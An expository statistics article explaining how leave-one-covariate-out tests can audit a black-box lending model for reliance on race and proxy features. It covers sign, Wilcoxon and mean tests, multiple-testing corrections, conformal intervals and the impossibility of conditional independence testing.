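# Leave-one-covariate-out tests as a black-box audit for reliance on protected attributes and proxy pairs

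## The audit question and three meanings of reliance

The leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) test is a statistical method for judging how much a prediction depends on one feature, or covariate. An analyst fits one predictor with the feature and another without it, then compares their errors on fresh data. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOCO as a measure of variable importance for analysts who do not believe that their own model is correct. That makes it attractive to people who audit automated decisions. Laws and company policies forbid or limit reliance on race, sex and some other characteristics, known as protected attributes, but an outsider checking whether a system complies seldom knows how it works.

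A lender might use a fixed model, f, to score loan applications from income, debts, postcode and a few other details, and lend to applicants who score above a cut-off. An outside auditor wants to find out whether f relies on race. The auditor can submit applications and see their scores, but cannot look inside f or retrain it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) addresses this situation with an audit for models that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. LOCO is harder to apply here because it requires refitting. The auditor can refit only a surrogate, a model trained to imitate the lender's scores, and then has to argue from the surrogate's behaviour to a conclusion about f.

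### What the auditor holds

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things that a company might open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained "skeleton" of the model, and the trained model. Any of the first three can lead to many trained models that behave differently, so an auditor who studied the lender's old loan files without access to f would learn only what f might do. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor should get at least query access to the trained model, which they call black-box access, though they grant that it gives no insight into the developers' intentions.

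Often the auditor gets only that minimum. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an auditor who lacks the model, its training data, its code and its documentation. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) starts with even less, a pool of records that the model has already labelled. For the lender, that would be a log of last year's applications with their scores. An auditor with live queries can submit the same application twice, changing only the race, but one with a log is limited to the people who applied, and two applicants who differ in race will usually differ in many other ways. Invented applications, however, contain no information about who really applies. *P2NIA* (2025) counts access to the real distribution of inputs as a strong prerequisite, and access to true outcomes as a strong assumption. Outcomes are especially scarce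 in lending because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The lender may not have race in its files. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) describes an arrangement in which a separate compliance team holds the protected attributes for auditing only, and the model's developers never see them. Without such a team, the auditor might estimate race from surnames and addresses. Some rules exclude estimates. Cen and Alur report that under New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, a candidate with no recorded race is left out of the analysis by race. Estimates also make the results harder to interpret, because if the auditor estimates race partly from the postcode, some of what the auditor labels "race" is postcode.

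### The vocabulary of a test

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the claim that the auditor keeps unless the data fit it badly. In the lender's case, the null hypothesis is usually that f does not rely on race, which amounts to a presumption of innocence.

The p-value measures how poorly the data fit the assumptions behind a test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption, including the null hypothesis, were correct. Suppose that leaving out race makes the prediction of the score worse for 60 of 100 applicants and better for the other 40. If worse and better were equally likely for each applicant, independently of the rest, predictions would get worse for 60 or more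 applicants in about 2.8% of samples, so the p-value is 0.028. This is not the probability that the lender is innocent. The p-value might also be small because a different assumption failed, for instance if the auditor tested twenty attributes and reported only the most damning result.

The level of a test is the rate of false alarms the auditor will tolerate, fixed before seeing the data. At a level of 5%, an audit wrongly flags at most one in twenty lenders for whom the null is true. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false null. If an audit has 80% power against a lender that deducts 30 points for race, it would flag that lender four times in five. Among tests that keep to their level, *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) ranks the one with the highest power as best. A large p-value does not clear a lender, because the test may have had little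 power. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the null, and the same data may be just as ordinary under many other hypotheses. With only 40 loan files, a test has so little power that the data will look consistent with the null for almost any lender.

Training data are the records used to fit a predictor, and test data are the records held back to measure its errors. The lender trained f on old loans that the auditor never sees. The auditor has 2,000 logged applications, and might fit surrogates on 1,000 of them and measure errors on the other 1,000. Statisticians call this sample splitting.

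The auditor also needs the records to be exchangeable. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines this as meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This is a weaker requirement than independence. If the auditor draws 2,000 files at random without replacement from an archive of 50,000, each draw slightly changes what remains for the next, so the files are dependent. But every order is equally likely, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this kind of sampling as an example of exchangeability. If the lender replaced its model in June, that year's files in date order are not exchangeable.

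A proxy is a permitted feature that stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can stand in for race in a segregated city. Deleting race from the lender's data does not solve the problem because a model can often infer it from the remaining data, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) separates two claims that people make with the word. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" means that the two are associated, so that one can be used to recreate the other. "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" adds a claim about what the model does with zip code. If f ignores postcode, the first claim can still be true, but the second is false.

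Tschantz also notes that a model may build a proxy out of several features that look innocent individually. Exclusive-or is an extreme case. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of association. Suppose the members of one racial group either live north of a river and bank with a savings society, or live south of it and bank elsewhere. Everyone else either lives north and banks elsewhere, or lives south and banks with the society. If each feature splits the applicants evenly and the two are independent of each other, neither feature alone gives any information about race, but together they determine it. The two features form a proxy pair, a term that also covers two features that each carry the same information about race.

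### Three null hypotheses

The claim "the model does not rely on race" is too vague to test. Let A be race, coded 0 or 1, X be everything else on the application, and S = f(A, X) be the score. If the form has no field for race, f does not depend on A.

The input null is the hypothesis that changing A alone never changes the score, so that f(0, x) = f(1, x) for every x. It concerns only the formula, not who applies for loans. An auditor with query access can test it directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in race. If f has no random element, one pair with different scores disproves the null, and no p-value is needed. No number of matching pairs proves it, since the next x might be an exception. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) notes that because nobody can reassign a person's race, researchers alter the race or gender that a decision-maker perceives.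 For the lender, that means changing the box ticked for race, or perhaps the applicant's first name. The input null does not cover how race may have shaped the applicant's income or address.

Under the conditional null, S is independent of A given X, which means that among applicants who match on every other recorded feature, the score carries no information about race. Whether this holds depends on the population as well as on f. If X contains every input that f uses apart from A, the input null implies the conditional null, because the score is then a function of X alone. In that case, rejecting the conditional null would show that f uses race. The inference fails if the lender also uses an input missing from the auditor's records, such as the type of phone that sent the application, and that input differs by race among otherwise similar people.

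For the LOCO null the auditor fits two predictors of S on the training half of the records: g, from A and X together, and h, from X only. The excess error for a new applicant is

Δ = |S − h(X)| − |S − g(A, X)|,

and the LOCO null is the hypothesis that the median of Δ (or, in another version, the mean) is at most zero. Lei and colleagues define both versions with the two fitted predictors held fixed. So this is a hypothesis about g and h. If the auditor shuffles the files and splits them again, there are two new predictors and, strictly speaking, a new hypothesis.

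Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, distinguish model reliance from algorithm reliance. Model reliance is how much the error of one fixed model grows when an analyst scrambles a feature in its input. Algorithm reliance is how much accuracy a learning procedure loses when the analyst reruns it without the feature. They point out that algorithm reliance compares two models, so it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature. LOCO measures algorithm reliance, while the audit question concerns model reliance. *Feature Importance* (2023) similarly distinguishes importance in a population, importance in a given estimator, and causal importance.

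The right meaning for an auditor depends on the purpose of the audit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank's loan applicants, who want to know what the bank's formula responds to, with biologists, who care about the genes and not about any particular model of them. An auditor of the lender is mostly in the applicants' position. If the auditor replaced S with actual repayment, LOCO would measure whether race helps predict who repays. That is a fact about borrowers, and it could be true even if f did not use race.

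### Three lenders that separate them

Three example lenders, with formulas simple enough to check by hand, show how much the hypotheses can differ. Suppose that half the applicants have A = 1, and that income is unrelated to everything else on the form. Every lender gives 500 points plus 2 for each thousand of income. The direct lender deducts 30 points if A = 1, and nothing else on its form reveals A. The postcode lender never reads A, but deducts 30 points for addresses in one district, where 80% of the applicants with A = 1 and 20% of the rest live. The duplicate lender deducts 30 points if A = 1, but its form also includes a permitted customer code, bought from a marketing firm, that equals A for every applicant. The table shows which hypotheses are true for each lender when the auditor's surrogates are accurate.

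| Lender | Input null | Conditional null | LOCO null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | false | false | false |
| Postcode | true | true | true |
| Duplicate | false | true | true |

For the direct lender, the three meanings of reliance agree. A predictor with race gets every score right. Without race, a predictor that guesses the average score is off by 15 points for every applicant, so Δ is 15 for everybody. But this agreement depends on the group sizes, the learner's loss function and how Δ is summarised. Suppose A = 1 for only a fifth of the applicants and the auditor's learner minimises absolute error instead of squared error. Without race, the learner predicts the majority's score for everyone, so Δ is 0 for four-fifths of the applicants and 30 for the rest. The mean is 6 but the median is 0, so the median version of the LOCO null is true even though the lender docks every minority applicant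 30 points.

The postcode lender's scores average 18 points lower for applicants with A = 1, yet all three nulls are true for this lender. This is redlining, which Adler and colleagues use to introduce what they call indirect influence. Income and postcode determine the score, so race adds no information about it once both are known. Ewald and colleagues make the general point with a noisy copy of a feature, which is associated with the target on its own but adds no information about it once the original is known. An auditor could drop race and postcode together, but Adler and colleagues object that this also discards whatever the postcode contributes apart from race.

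Even here, whether the LOCO null holds depends on the auditor's learner. Postcode has thousands of values, and a crude learner may find no pattern in them. Its predictor without race would miss every score by 15 points. With race, it would miss four-fifths of the scores by 6 points and the rest by 24, so Δ is 9 for most applicants and −9 for the others, and both the median and the mean are positive. The LOCO null is now false because the surrogate failed to learn the postcode pattern, although the conditional null is still true.

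The duplicate lender reads race, and flipping A in a query while leaving the code unchanged moves the score by 30 points. The logged data don't show this because the code determines A. The conditional null therefore holds trivially, and a predictor without race predicts the score equally well by using the code. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) derives the same result for two features that duplicate each other: the LOCO importance of each is zero, whatever weight each has in the formula. The query that reveals the lender's use of race describes an applicant who cannot exist, with A = 1 and a code of 0. Chen and colleagues mention the complaint that methods of this sort evaluate a model on impossible data points. That seems a minor drawback if the question is what the formula reads.

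### The kinds of evidence

Whether LOCO can serve the lender's auditor depends partly on what can be proved about it. A theorem about false alarms applies to every lender that meets its assumptions, however strange the formula, but not to other lenders. In a simulation, the researcher chooses both the formula and the population, as with the toy lenders, and so can count false alarms and misses over thousands of runs. These counts hold only for the populations simulated.

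Controlled checks use trained models whose inputs the researcher knows or has set. For example, a researcher might train two credit models on the same loan files, one with race and one without, and see whether an audit can distinguish them. Studies of deployed systems come closest to the auditor's real position, with actual applicants and a formula that nobody outside the company has seen. They can show what results a test gives in practice and how often the data it needs are missing. They usually cannot show that the results were right, because researchers cannot check them against the formula.

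## What has been proved about the leave-one-covariate-out test

Applied to the lender's 2,000 logged applications, the procedure of Lei and colleagues has four steps.

1. Split the applications at random into a training half and a test half, with 1,000 in each.
2. On the training half, fit g to predict the score S from race and everything else. Then run the same learner again without race to get h.
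3. For each applicant in the test half, compute the excess error Δ, the absolute error of h minus that of g.
4. Test whether these 1,000 differences tend to lie above zero.

To test another feature, such as sex, the auditor refits h without that feature instead.

The guarantees come from the split. Once step 2 is over, g and h are fixed formulas. If the test applicants are independent draws from one population, their excess errors are independent draws from one distribution. Each Δ is a single number however long the application form is, so a form with 500 fields causes no more trouble at step 4 than a form with five. The distribution has a mean and a median,

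θ = E[Δ | training half] and m = median[Δ | training half],

and Lei and colleagues give tests of θ ≤ 0 against θ > 0, and of m ≤ 0 against m > 0. Neither g nor h has to be accurate. With a bad learner the auditor still gets a valid test, but of a less interesting hypothesis.

### The sign test

The simplest test of the median counts the positive Δs. If the median is at most zero, each test applicant has at most an even chance of a positive Δ. The auditor can therefore compare the count with the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses:

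p = P(Bin(n, ½) ≥ number of positive Δs),

where n is the number of test applicants and Bin(n, ½) is the number of heads in n tosses. This formula involves no approximation, so it is as good for 20 applicants as for 20,000. With 100 test applicants, 59 positive differences give a p-value of 0.044 and 58 give 0.067, so at the 5% level the auditor needs 59. With 1,000 applicants, 527 are enough, which is just under 53%.

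The test is valid at any sample size, but it has more power with a larger sample. Suppose that knowing race improves the prediction for 55% of the population and worsens it for the rest. The sign test would detect this about 24% of the time with 100 test applicants, and about 93% of the time with 1,000.

Statisticians call the test exact because its false-alarm rate can't exceed the level at any sample size. The rate can be lower than the level because counts are whole numbers. With a cut-off of 59 in 100, it is at most 4.4%. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) presents the two-sided test as a randomisation test, in which the analyst flips the signs of the observed differences in every possible combination and checks whether the real imbalance is extreme among the results. That version raises the false-alarm rate to exactly 5% by rejecting at random in borderline cases.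 In the one-sided test with 100 applicants, the auditor would have to flag, at random, about a quarter of lenders with 58 positive differences. A regulator would probably struggle to defend that, so a slightly conservative test seems preferable.

Lei and colleagues list continuity as the sign test's only condition on the distribution of Δ. Continuity rules out ties at zero, but the one-sided test is still valid without it if the auditor counts a zero as "not positive", because the probability of a value strictly above the median is at most one half.

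The coin-tossing argument requires applicants to be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose a software fault on the day of the export gives every Δ the same sign, positive or negative with equal probability. The records are still exchangeable, because shuffling them doesn't change their joint distribution, but 100 positive signs provide no more evidence than one.

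### The Wilcoxon test and the mean

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes into account the sizes of the differences, which the sign test ignores. The auditor ranks the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. This usually gives more power than the sign test. But the p-value assumes that each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of its size, which is true only if the distribution of Δ is symmetric around zero.

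Without symmetry, the Wilcoxon test can give a small p-value even when positive and negative differences are equally common. Suppose half the population has a Δ between −1 and 0, and the other half has a Δ above 1. In a sample of 100 with 50 of each, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.54. The 50 positive differences take ranks 51 to 100, which sum to 3,775. Under symmetry the expected sum is 2,525 with a standard deviation of about 291, so the Wilcoxon p-value is roughly 0.00001. This small p-value comes from the asymmetry, but the auditor would report it as evidence of a positive median.

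An auditor should expect asymmetry, because a model may well use race heavily for a few applicants and hardly at all for the others. The sign test therefore seems the safer choice if the guarantee is the reason for using LOCO. Common practice is different, and *WVIM*, a documentation page for the R package xplainfi, gives the Wilcoxon test as the default. The same page warns that departing from the original recipe of absolute errors, medians and a single split may void the guarantees. For the sign test, the warning about absolute errors is too broad, because replacing them with squared errors changes what Δ measures but leaves the signs independent given the training half. Reusing records across several splits can void the guarantee, because the Δs then depend on each other.

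For the mean, Lei and colleagues offer the textbook interval

θ̂ ± z·s/√n,

where θ̂ is the average of the n test differences, s is their standard deviation, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The one-sided test rejects at the 5% level when θ̂ is more than 1.645 standard errors (s/√n) above zero. Both rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws are nearly normal, so the stated confidence is correct only in the limit of large samples. Δ must also have a finite variance. How fast the approximation improves depends on how lopsided the distribution is.

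The test's false-alarm rate can be far above the 5% the auditor intended. Suppose that knowing race improves the prediction by 1 point for 99% of applicants and worsens it by 99 points for the other 1%. The mean improvement is exactly zero, so the null is true. Yet 37% of samples of 100 applicants contain nobody from the 1%. In those samples every prediction improves by 1 point, with no variation, so the auditor would reject the null with apparent certainty. The false-alarm rate is therefore 37%. A larger sample would lower the rate in this example, but for any sample size there is another example, with a rarer and larger loss, where the rate is again 37%.

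### What the median misses

The median, however, can miss a large effect confined to a small part of the population. Suppose Δ is +10 for 10% of the population and −0.1 for everybody else. This could happen if the lender deducts points for race only from applicants with an unusual combination of debts and income, while the extra input makes g slightly noisier for the rest. The mean of Δ is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The median is −0.1, so the median version of the LOCO null is true, and an auditor who uses the sign test has no reason to flag the lender. The table shows the results the three tests would give at the 5% level for a sample of 100 applicants with these proportions.

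| Test | Condition on Δ | Valid in small samples | Result | Needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | none | yes | 10 positive | 59 positive |
| Wilcoxon | symmetry | yes | rank sum 955 | about 3,000 |
| Mean | finite variance | no | 3.0 standard errors above zero | 1.645 |

More data would not help the sign test, because its null hypothesis is true here. The problem is the choice of hypothesis. Anti-discrimination audits are often about minorities, and a harm to 10% of applicants cannot move the median much, however severe it is.

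The sign test can also flag a lender when knowing race makes predictions worse on average. If knowing race improves the prediction by 0.1 points for 60% of applicants and worsens it by 10 points for the other 40%, the median improvement is 0.1 points but the mean is −3.94.

Running the sign test on a subgroup is a partial remedy. An auditor who suspects beforehand that the lender penalises race only among applicants with large debts can test those applicants separately. In the example with a Δ of +10, a correctly chosen subgroup would have only positive differences. The auditor has to choose the subgroup without looking at the test half, and each additional subgroup counts as another test. For a harm nobody thought to look for, the mean is the better summary, provided the sample is large and a few extreme differences don't decide the result.

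### Yes-or-no outputs

Many lenders tell outsiders only whether they approved an application. If the surrogates also predict "approve" or "decline", Δ can only be +1 (g is right and h is wrong), −1 (the reverse) or 0 (both are right or both are wrong). For most applicants g and h will agree, so the median of Δ is zero whatever the lender does, and a sign test that counts zeros as "not positive" will almost never reject.

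The usual fix is to drop the zeros. Suppose that of 1,000 test applicants, 940 have a Δ of zero, 40 have +1 and 20 have −1. Dropping the zeros leaves 60 differences, 40 of them positive. A fair coin gives 40 or more heads in 60 tosses with probability 0.007.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that this is valid. The paper is about AI agents that modify themselves and compare the new version with the old one on a benchmark, but the proof applies here because differences between pass-or-fail results take the same three values. Let q₊ and q₋ be the probabilities of +1 and −1. The mean of Δ is q₊ − q₋, so it is at most zero exactly when a non-zero difference has at most an even chance of being positive. Given the number of non-zero differences, the positive ones behave like the heads of a coin that is fair or biased towards tails. If every difference is zero, the p-value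 is 1.

So for yes-or-no outputs, dropping the zeros gives an exact finite-sample test of the mean, which is the difference between the two error rates. In the example, leaving out race raises the error rate by 2 percentage points. The exact test removes the main drawback of the mean, and it suggests that an auditor may get a cleaner guarantee from a lender's decisions than from its scores, though decisions contain less information.

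With numerical scores, a test that drops the zeros checks whether improvements are more common than deteriorations, whatever their size. This works for the direct lender whose learner minimises absolute error, where Δ was 30 for a fifth of the applicants and 0 for the rest. In 100 test applicants there would be about 20 positive differences and no negative ones, giving a p-value of about one in a million. Dropping the zeros does not help in the case where Δ is −0.1 for the majority, because those differences are not zero and so remain in the test.

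### Testing several features

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a lender that uses none of the 20 attributes tested, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. Lei and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of features tested. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so running the 20 tests at 0.25% each keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. This holds even if the tests are dependent, as they will be when they use the same applicants.

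Correcting for multiple tests raises the sign test's threshold only modestly. With 100 test applicants, an auditor needs 59 positive differences for a significant result when testing one attribute, 63 per attribute when testing five, and 65 per attribute when testing 20.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish two error rates. One is the chance of any false alarm, which Bonferroni limits. The other is the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. Limiting only the false-discovery rate gives more power, and they consider it sufficient for exploratory work. An auditor could take this approach when deciding which of 200 form fields deserve a closer look, but Bonferroni is easier to justify if a flag amounts to an accusation.

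Lei and colleagues tried the corrected test on one simulated dataset with 200 records and 500 independent standard normal features. Only the first five features affected the outcome, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with variance 4, and the noise had variance 1. On the first half of the records they fitted the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It kept the five relevant features and 12 irrelevant ones. They refitted the lasso without each of these 17 in turn and used the second half of the records to compute Wilcoxon intervals for the median excess error. They aimed for 90% confidence in all 17 intervals together, so each one had an error rate of 0.1/17, or about 0.6%. The intervals for the five relevant features were well above zero, and the other 12 were around zero.

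They divided by 17 rather than 500 because they had chosen the 17 features without using the second half of the records. An auditor can likewise use the training half to choose which features to test. However, the experiment is weak evidence about error rates because it uses a single dataset with strong effects, a true relationship that is linear and so suits the lasso, and no correlation between features, whereas race on a loan form correlates with many other things.

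### Guarantees for the mean and the median

In *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018) show that sample splitting gives valid intervals for LOCO quantities however the analyst chooses and fits a model on the training half. They want this generality because analysts plot the data, remove outliers and try several models, and a guarantee that covered only one fixed procedure would leave room for unconscious bias. The lender's auditor could therefore try ten learners on the training half and keep a favourite without correcting the final test.

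Their result for the median is the strongest. The auditor sorts the n test differences and takes as the interval the values at positions

n/2 ± √((n/2)·log(2k/α)),

rounded inwards, where k is the number of features tested and 1 − α is the confidence level. This interval contains the true median with at least that confidence for every n and every distribution. Ties do no harm, and the median need not even be unique. With 100 applicants, one feature and 95% confidence, the interval runs from the 37th smallest difference to the 63rd. It lies above zero only if at least 64 differences are positive. The exact two-sided sign test needs 61, so the simple formula costs a little power.

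Rinaldo and colleagues also bound the interval's width. If enough of the population has a Δ close to the median, the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The interval may not shrink at all if the distribution has a gap around the median.

The mean needed more engineering. The theory of normal approximation breaks down when Δ has almost no variance, and that is just what happens with an innocent lender. If the lasso gives race no weight, g and h are the same formula, every Δ is zero, and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. Rinaldo and colleagues get around this by adding a small random number, uniform between −ε and ε, to every difference. They also assume that the outcomes lie between −A and A, and they cut off predictions at ±τ. For k features and n test records, the estimated means are then all within

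(2(A + τ) + ε)·√(2(log k + log n)/n)

of the true ones, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n.

This bound holds for finite samples but is too loose to help the lender's auditor. Suppose scores run from 500 to 700. Subtracting 600 from each score gives A = 100, and the auditor might set τ = 100 and ε = 1. With 1,000 test applicants and one feature, the bound is about 47 points. The direct lender's 30-point deduction produces a mean Δ of 15 points, and the auditor would need about 13,600 test applicants to bring the bound below 15.

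A theorem also limits how far the true confidence of the narrower intervals, which are based on the normal approximation, can fall below the stated level. One term in this limit is proportional to ((log nk)⁷/n)^(1/6). For one feature and 1,000 test applicants, this factor is about 3 before multiplication by constants, and for realistic audits it drops below 1 only at around two billion applicants. A limit above 1 guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore shows that the intervals' true confidence approaches the stated level as the sample grows, uniformly over bounded distributions, but an auditor needs other evidence that the intervals are reliable with 1,000 applicants.

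Rinaldo and colleagues simulated data with 50 features, a partly non-linear true relationship and heavy-tailed noise. They selected features with the lasso and computed intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates the variability of a result by resampling the test records. The intervals for the mean LOCO value had accurate coverage even in small samples. The intervals for ordinary regression coefficients were meant to contain the best linear approximation 95% of the time, but did so only 80% to 90% of the time until the samples grew. This is one design, but it supports their argument that LOCO values are easier to estimate reliably than coefficients when the model is wrong.

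Splitting also leaves the surrogates less data to learn from, because half the records are used for testing. They call this the inference-prediction tradeoff. In a toy problem of picking out the largest of 1,000 averages, an estimate from 50 records had a larger error than one from all 100. The lender's auditor might similarly miss a weak dependence on race because 1,000 training applications were too few for g to learn it.

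### Irrelevant features that pass the test

A valid test of the LOCO null can reject it for a feature that has no effect on the outcome. mlr-org, the group that maintains xplainfi and related R packages, demonstrates the test on 2,000 simulated records with four features. Only x1 and x3 affect the outcome, while x2 is correlated with x1 and x4 is noise. With random forests as the learner and a Bonferroni correction, the Wilcoxon p-values were about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for x2 and 10⁻¹¹ for x4. A test of the mean also rejected strongly for both, so asymmetry alone does not explain the result. Burk and colleagues ran a similar example with 5,000 records and got even smaller p-values for x2 and x4.

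In the mlr-org example, the median excess error was only about 0.02 for each irrelevant feature, compared with 0.81 for x1 and 0.52 for x3. But an auditor who reported only p-values would have flagged all four.

*Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024) includes an identity that explains how this can happen. The paper is about estimating how the effect of a treatment varies between people, and it uses squared errors, but the same algebra applies to scores:

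expected LOCO value = true importance + estimation error of h − estimation error of g.

A feature's true importance here is the accuracy lost when the best possible predictor has to do without it. For an irrelevant feature this is zero, but the expected LOCO value is positive whenever h, fitted without the feature, approximates its target worse than g, fitted with it, approximates its own. In these examples a software default probably makes h worse, even though g has a useless input and would often be expected to do worse. At each split of a tree, the random-forest program considers only some of the features, by default the square root of the total, rounded down. That is two features out of four but only one out of three, so deleting any feature, even pure noise, makes the forest split on a feature picked at random.

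If this explanation is right, the two fitted forests did differ in accuracy, so the LOCO null was false for x2 and x4 and rejecting it was correct. An auditor could reduce the problem by giving h a column of random values in place of race, so that both forests have the same number of inputs, or by fixing the number of features considered at each split.

Larger samples would shrink both estimation errors if the learner can approximate the truth. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that LOCO gives an irrelevant feature an importance of zero in the limit, but that its estimates in finite samples vary a lot and are often not zero. The interval for the mean can't be used to test the conditional null through the true importance. According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), the estimate has no normal limit when the true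 importance is zero, which is the case the test has to get right. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, list two repairs from earlier work. One fits the second predictor on separate data, which substantially reduces power, and the other artificially inflates the variance.

### Intervals for a single applicant

Lei and colleagues also propose a local version of LOCO, which gives each new person an interval for Δ. It builds on conformal prediction, which puts a valid range around any predictor's output. The auditor computes the error |S − g(A, X)| for each of the 1,000 test applicants and takes d, the 901st smallest. For a new applicant, the range C runs from d below g's prediction to d above it. If the records are exchangeable, the new applicant's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so C contains the new score with at least 90% probability.

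From C the auditor derives an interval for Δ by trying every score y in the range:

W = { |y − h(X)| − |y − g(A, X)| : y in C }.

Suppose g predicts 600 for a new applicant and h predicts 615. If d is 5, the score should lie between 595 and 605, so Δ ranges from 5 to 15. If d is 10, the score could be as high as 610, which is closer to 615 than to 600, so Δ ranges from −5 to 15. The interval for Δ stays above zero only if d is less than half the gap between the two predictions.

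The auditor doesn't need a Bonferroni correction for these intervals, because W for race, sex, age and every other feature can be computed from the same C. Whenever C contains the true score, which happens at least 90% of the time, all the intervals contain their true Δs simultaneously. This guarantee still holds if the auditor looks at all the intervals and reports only the most striking feature.

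Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The first three affected the outcome through sine curves, two of which were flat over half the range, and the last three had no effect. They fitted an additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each feature, and computed 90% intervals. For the first three features, many intervals were entirely above zero, just where the true curves were far from zero. All the intervals for the last three features contained zero. The additive model had the same form as the true relationship, so the simulation shows what the method can do under favourable conditions.

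The 90% is an average over applicants. Among 1,000 new applicants, about 100 intervals may miss, and the theorem allows all the misses to fall on the same kind of person, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. Lei and colleagues point out that intervals of finite length can't guarantee 90% for every kind of applicant without further assumptions about the data and the learner. In another of their simulations, where the noise grew with the single feature x, a standard conformal band covered 89.7% of new outcomes overall, but too many at small values of x and too few at large ones.

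Picking out individuals makes this worse. If only 80 of the 1,000 intervals lie above zero, all 80 could be among the misses. Lei and colleagues recommend interpreting the intervals only loosely as local statements. An auditor should not tell an applicant, from one interval, that there is a 90% chance that race improved the prediction of her score.

If a person's score is already in the log, Δ is known and needs no interval, but it still compares two surrogates rather than two outputs of the lender's formula.

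## What has been proved impossible when testing given all other features

LOCO's guarantees are about two fitted predictors, but an auditor would often rather test the conditional null, under which the score S carries no information about race, A, once the other features, X, are known. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no general test of this hypothesis can work. If the features in X are continuous and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in every population where the null is true, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time in every population where the null is false. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

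The theorem holds for every sample size, for randomized tests, and for data confined to a fixed range. It applies only to tests of conditional independence. An auditor can test whether race and score are independent overall by shuffling the race column many times and checking whether the real association is unusually strong compared with the shuffled data. Testing independence given income this way would require shuffling race among applicants with the same income, but if income is continuous, no two applicants have the same income.

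### Hiding race in the decimals

For each lender that violates the conditional null, the proof constructs a twin that satisfies it but produces nearly identical data. The direct lender, for example, deducts 30 points if A = 1. Its twin serves a hypothetical population in which the thirtieth decimal place of each applicant's income is odd if A = 1 and even otherwise. The twin never reads race, but deducts 30 points if that digit is odd. Income determines race in this population, so the conditional null is true for the twin. The two lenders' files are the same to 29 decimal places, so a test that flags the direct lender more than 5% of the time will normally flag the twin more than 5% of the time too, which violates the test's 5% limit on false positives.

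A test could look at the thirtieth decimal place, so Shah and Peters consider many ways to hide the information and show that, for any given test, at least one of them works. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* describes this as a blind spot that every test has.

Shah and Peters show that a guilty lender's data need not be nearly indistinguishable from any particular innocent lender's. Some populations where the null is false differ from every population where it is true by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. An auditor who knew which innocent lender to worry about could rule it out by checking the right digit. Testing is still hard because a valid test has to guard against all innocent lenders at once.

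The auditor has to assume that no lender reads the thirtieth decimal place of an income. This is plausible, but the data can't rule such lenders out. The theorem applies only to logged data. With query access, the auditor could flip the race on an application, and the direct lender's score would move by 30 points while the twin's stayed the same.

### A binary attribute

Most audits compare two groups on features such as income and age, so A is binary and X is at least partly continuous. The hardness result still applies to these audits because, as Shah and Peters point out, their proof needs continuity only in X. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives a new proof of the result and studies how far smoothness assumptions make testing possible, including when both variables under test are discrete.

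The original theorem requires independent draws from a single population, so it does not cover an audit that pulls exactly 500 files from each group. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove the same impossibility for two samples of fixed size.

Real forms record income in whole pounds or dollars, so strictly speaking X is discrete and exact tests exist. The auditor can run a valid test by shuffling race among applicants with identical forms. But ten fields with ten possible answers each make ten billion possible forms, and the auditor has 2,000 applications. A form that only one applicant submitted contributes nothing to the test, so the test would have almost no power.

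### Why LOCO is not a test of the conditional null

The theorem does not apply to LOCO because LOCO tests a different hypothesis. LOCO would reject for the twin lender, because the auditor's learner will not detect a pattern in the thirtieth decimal place. As with the crude learner that failed to detect the postcode pattern, the rejection is correct about g and h but is a false rejection of the conditional null.

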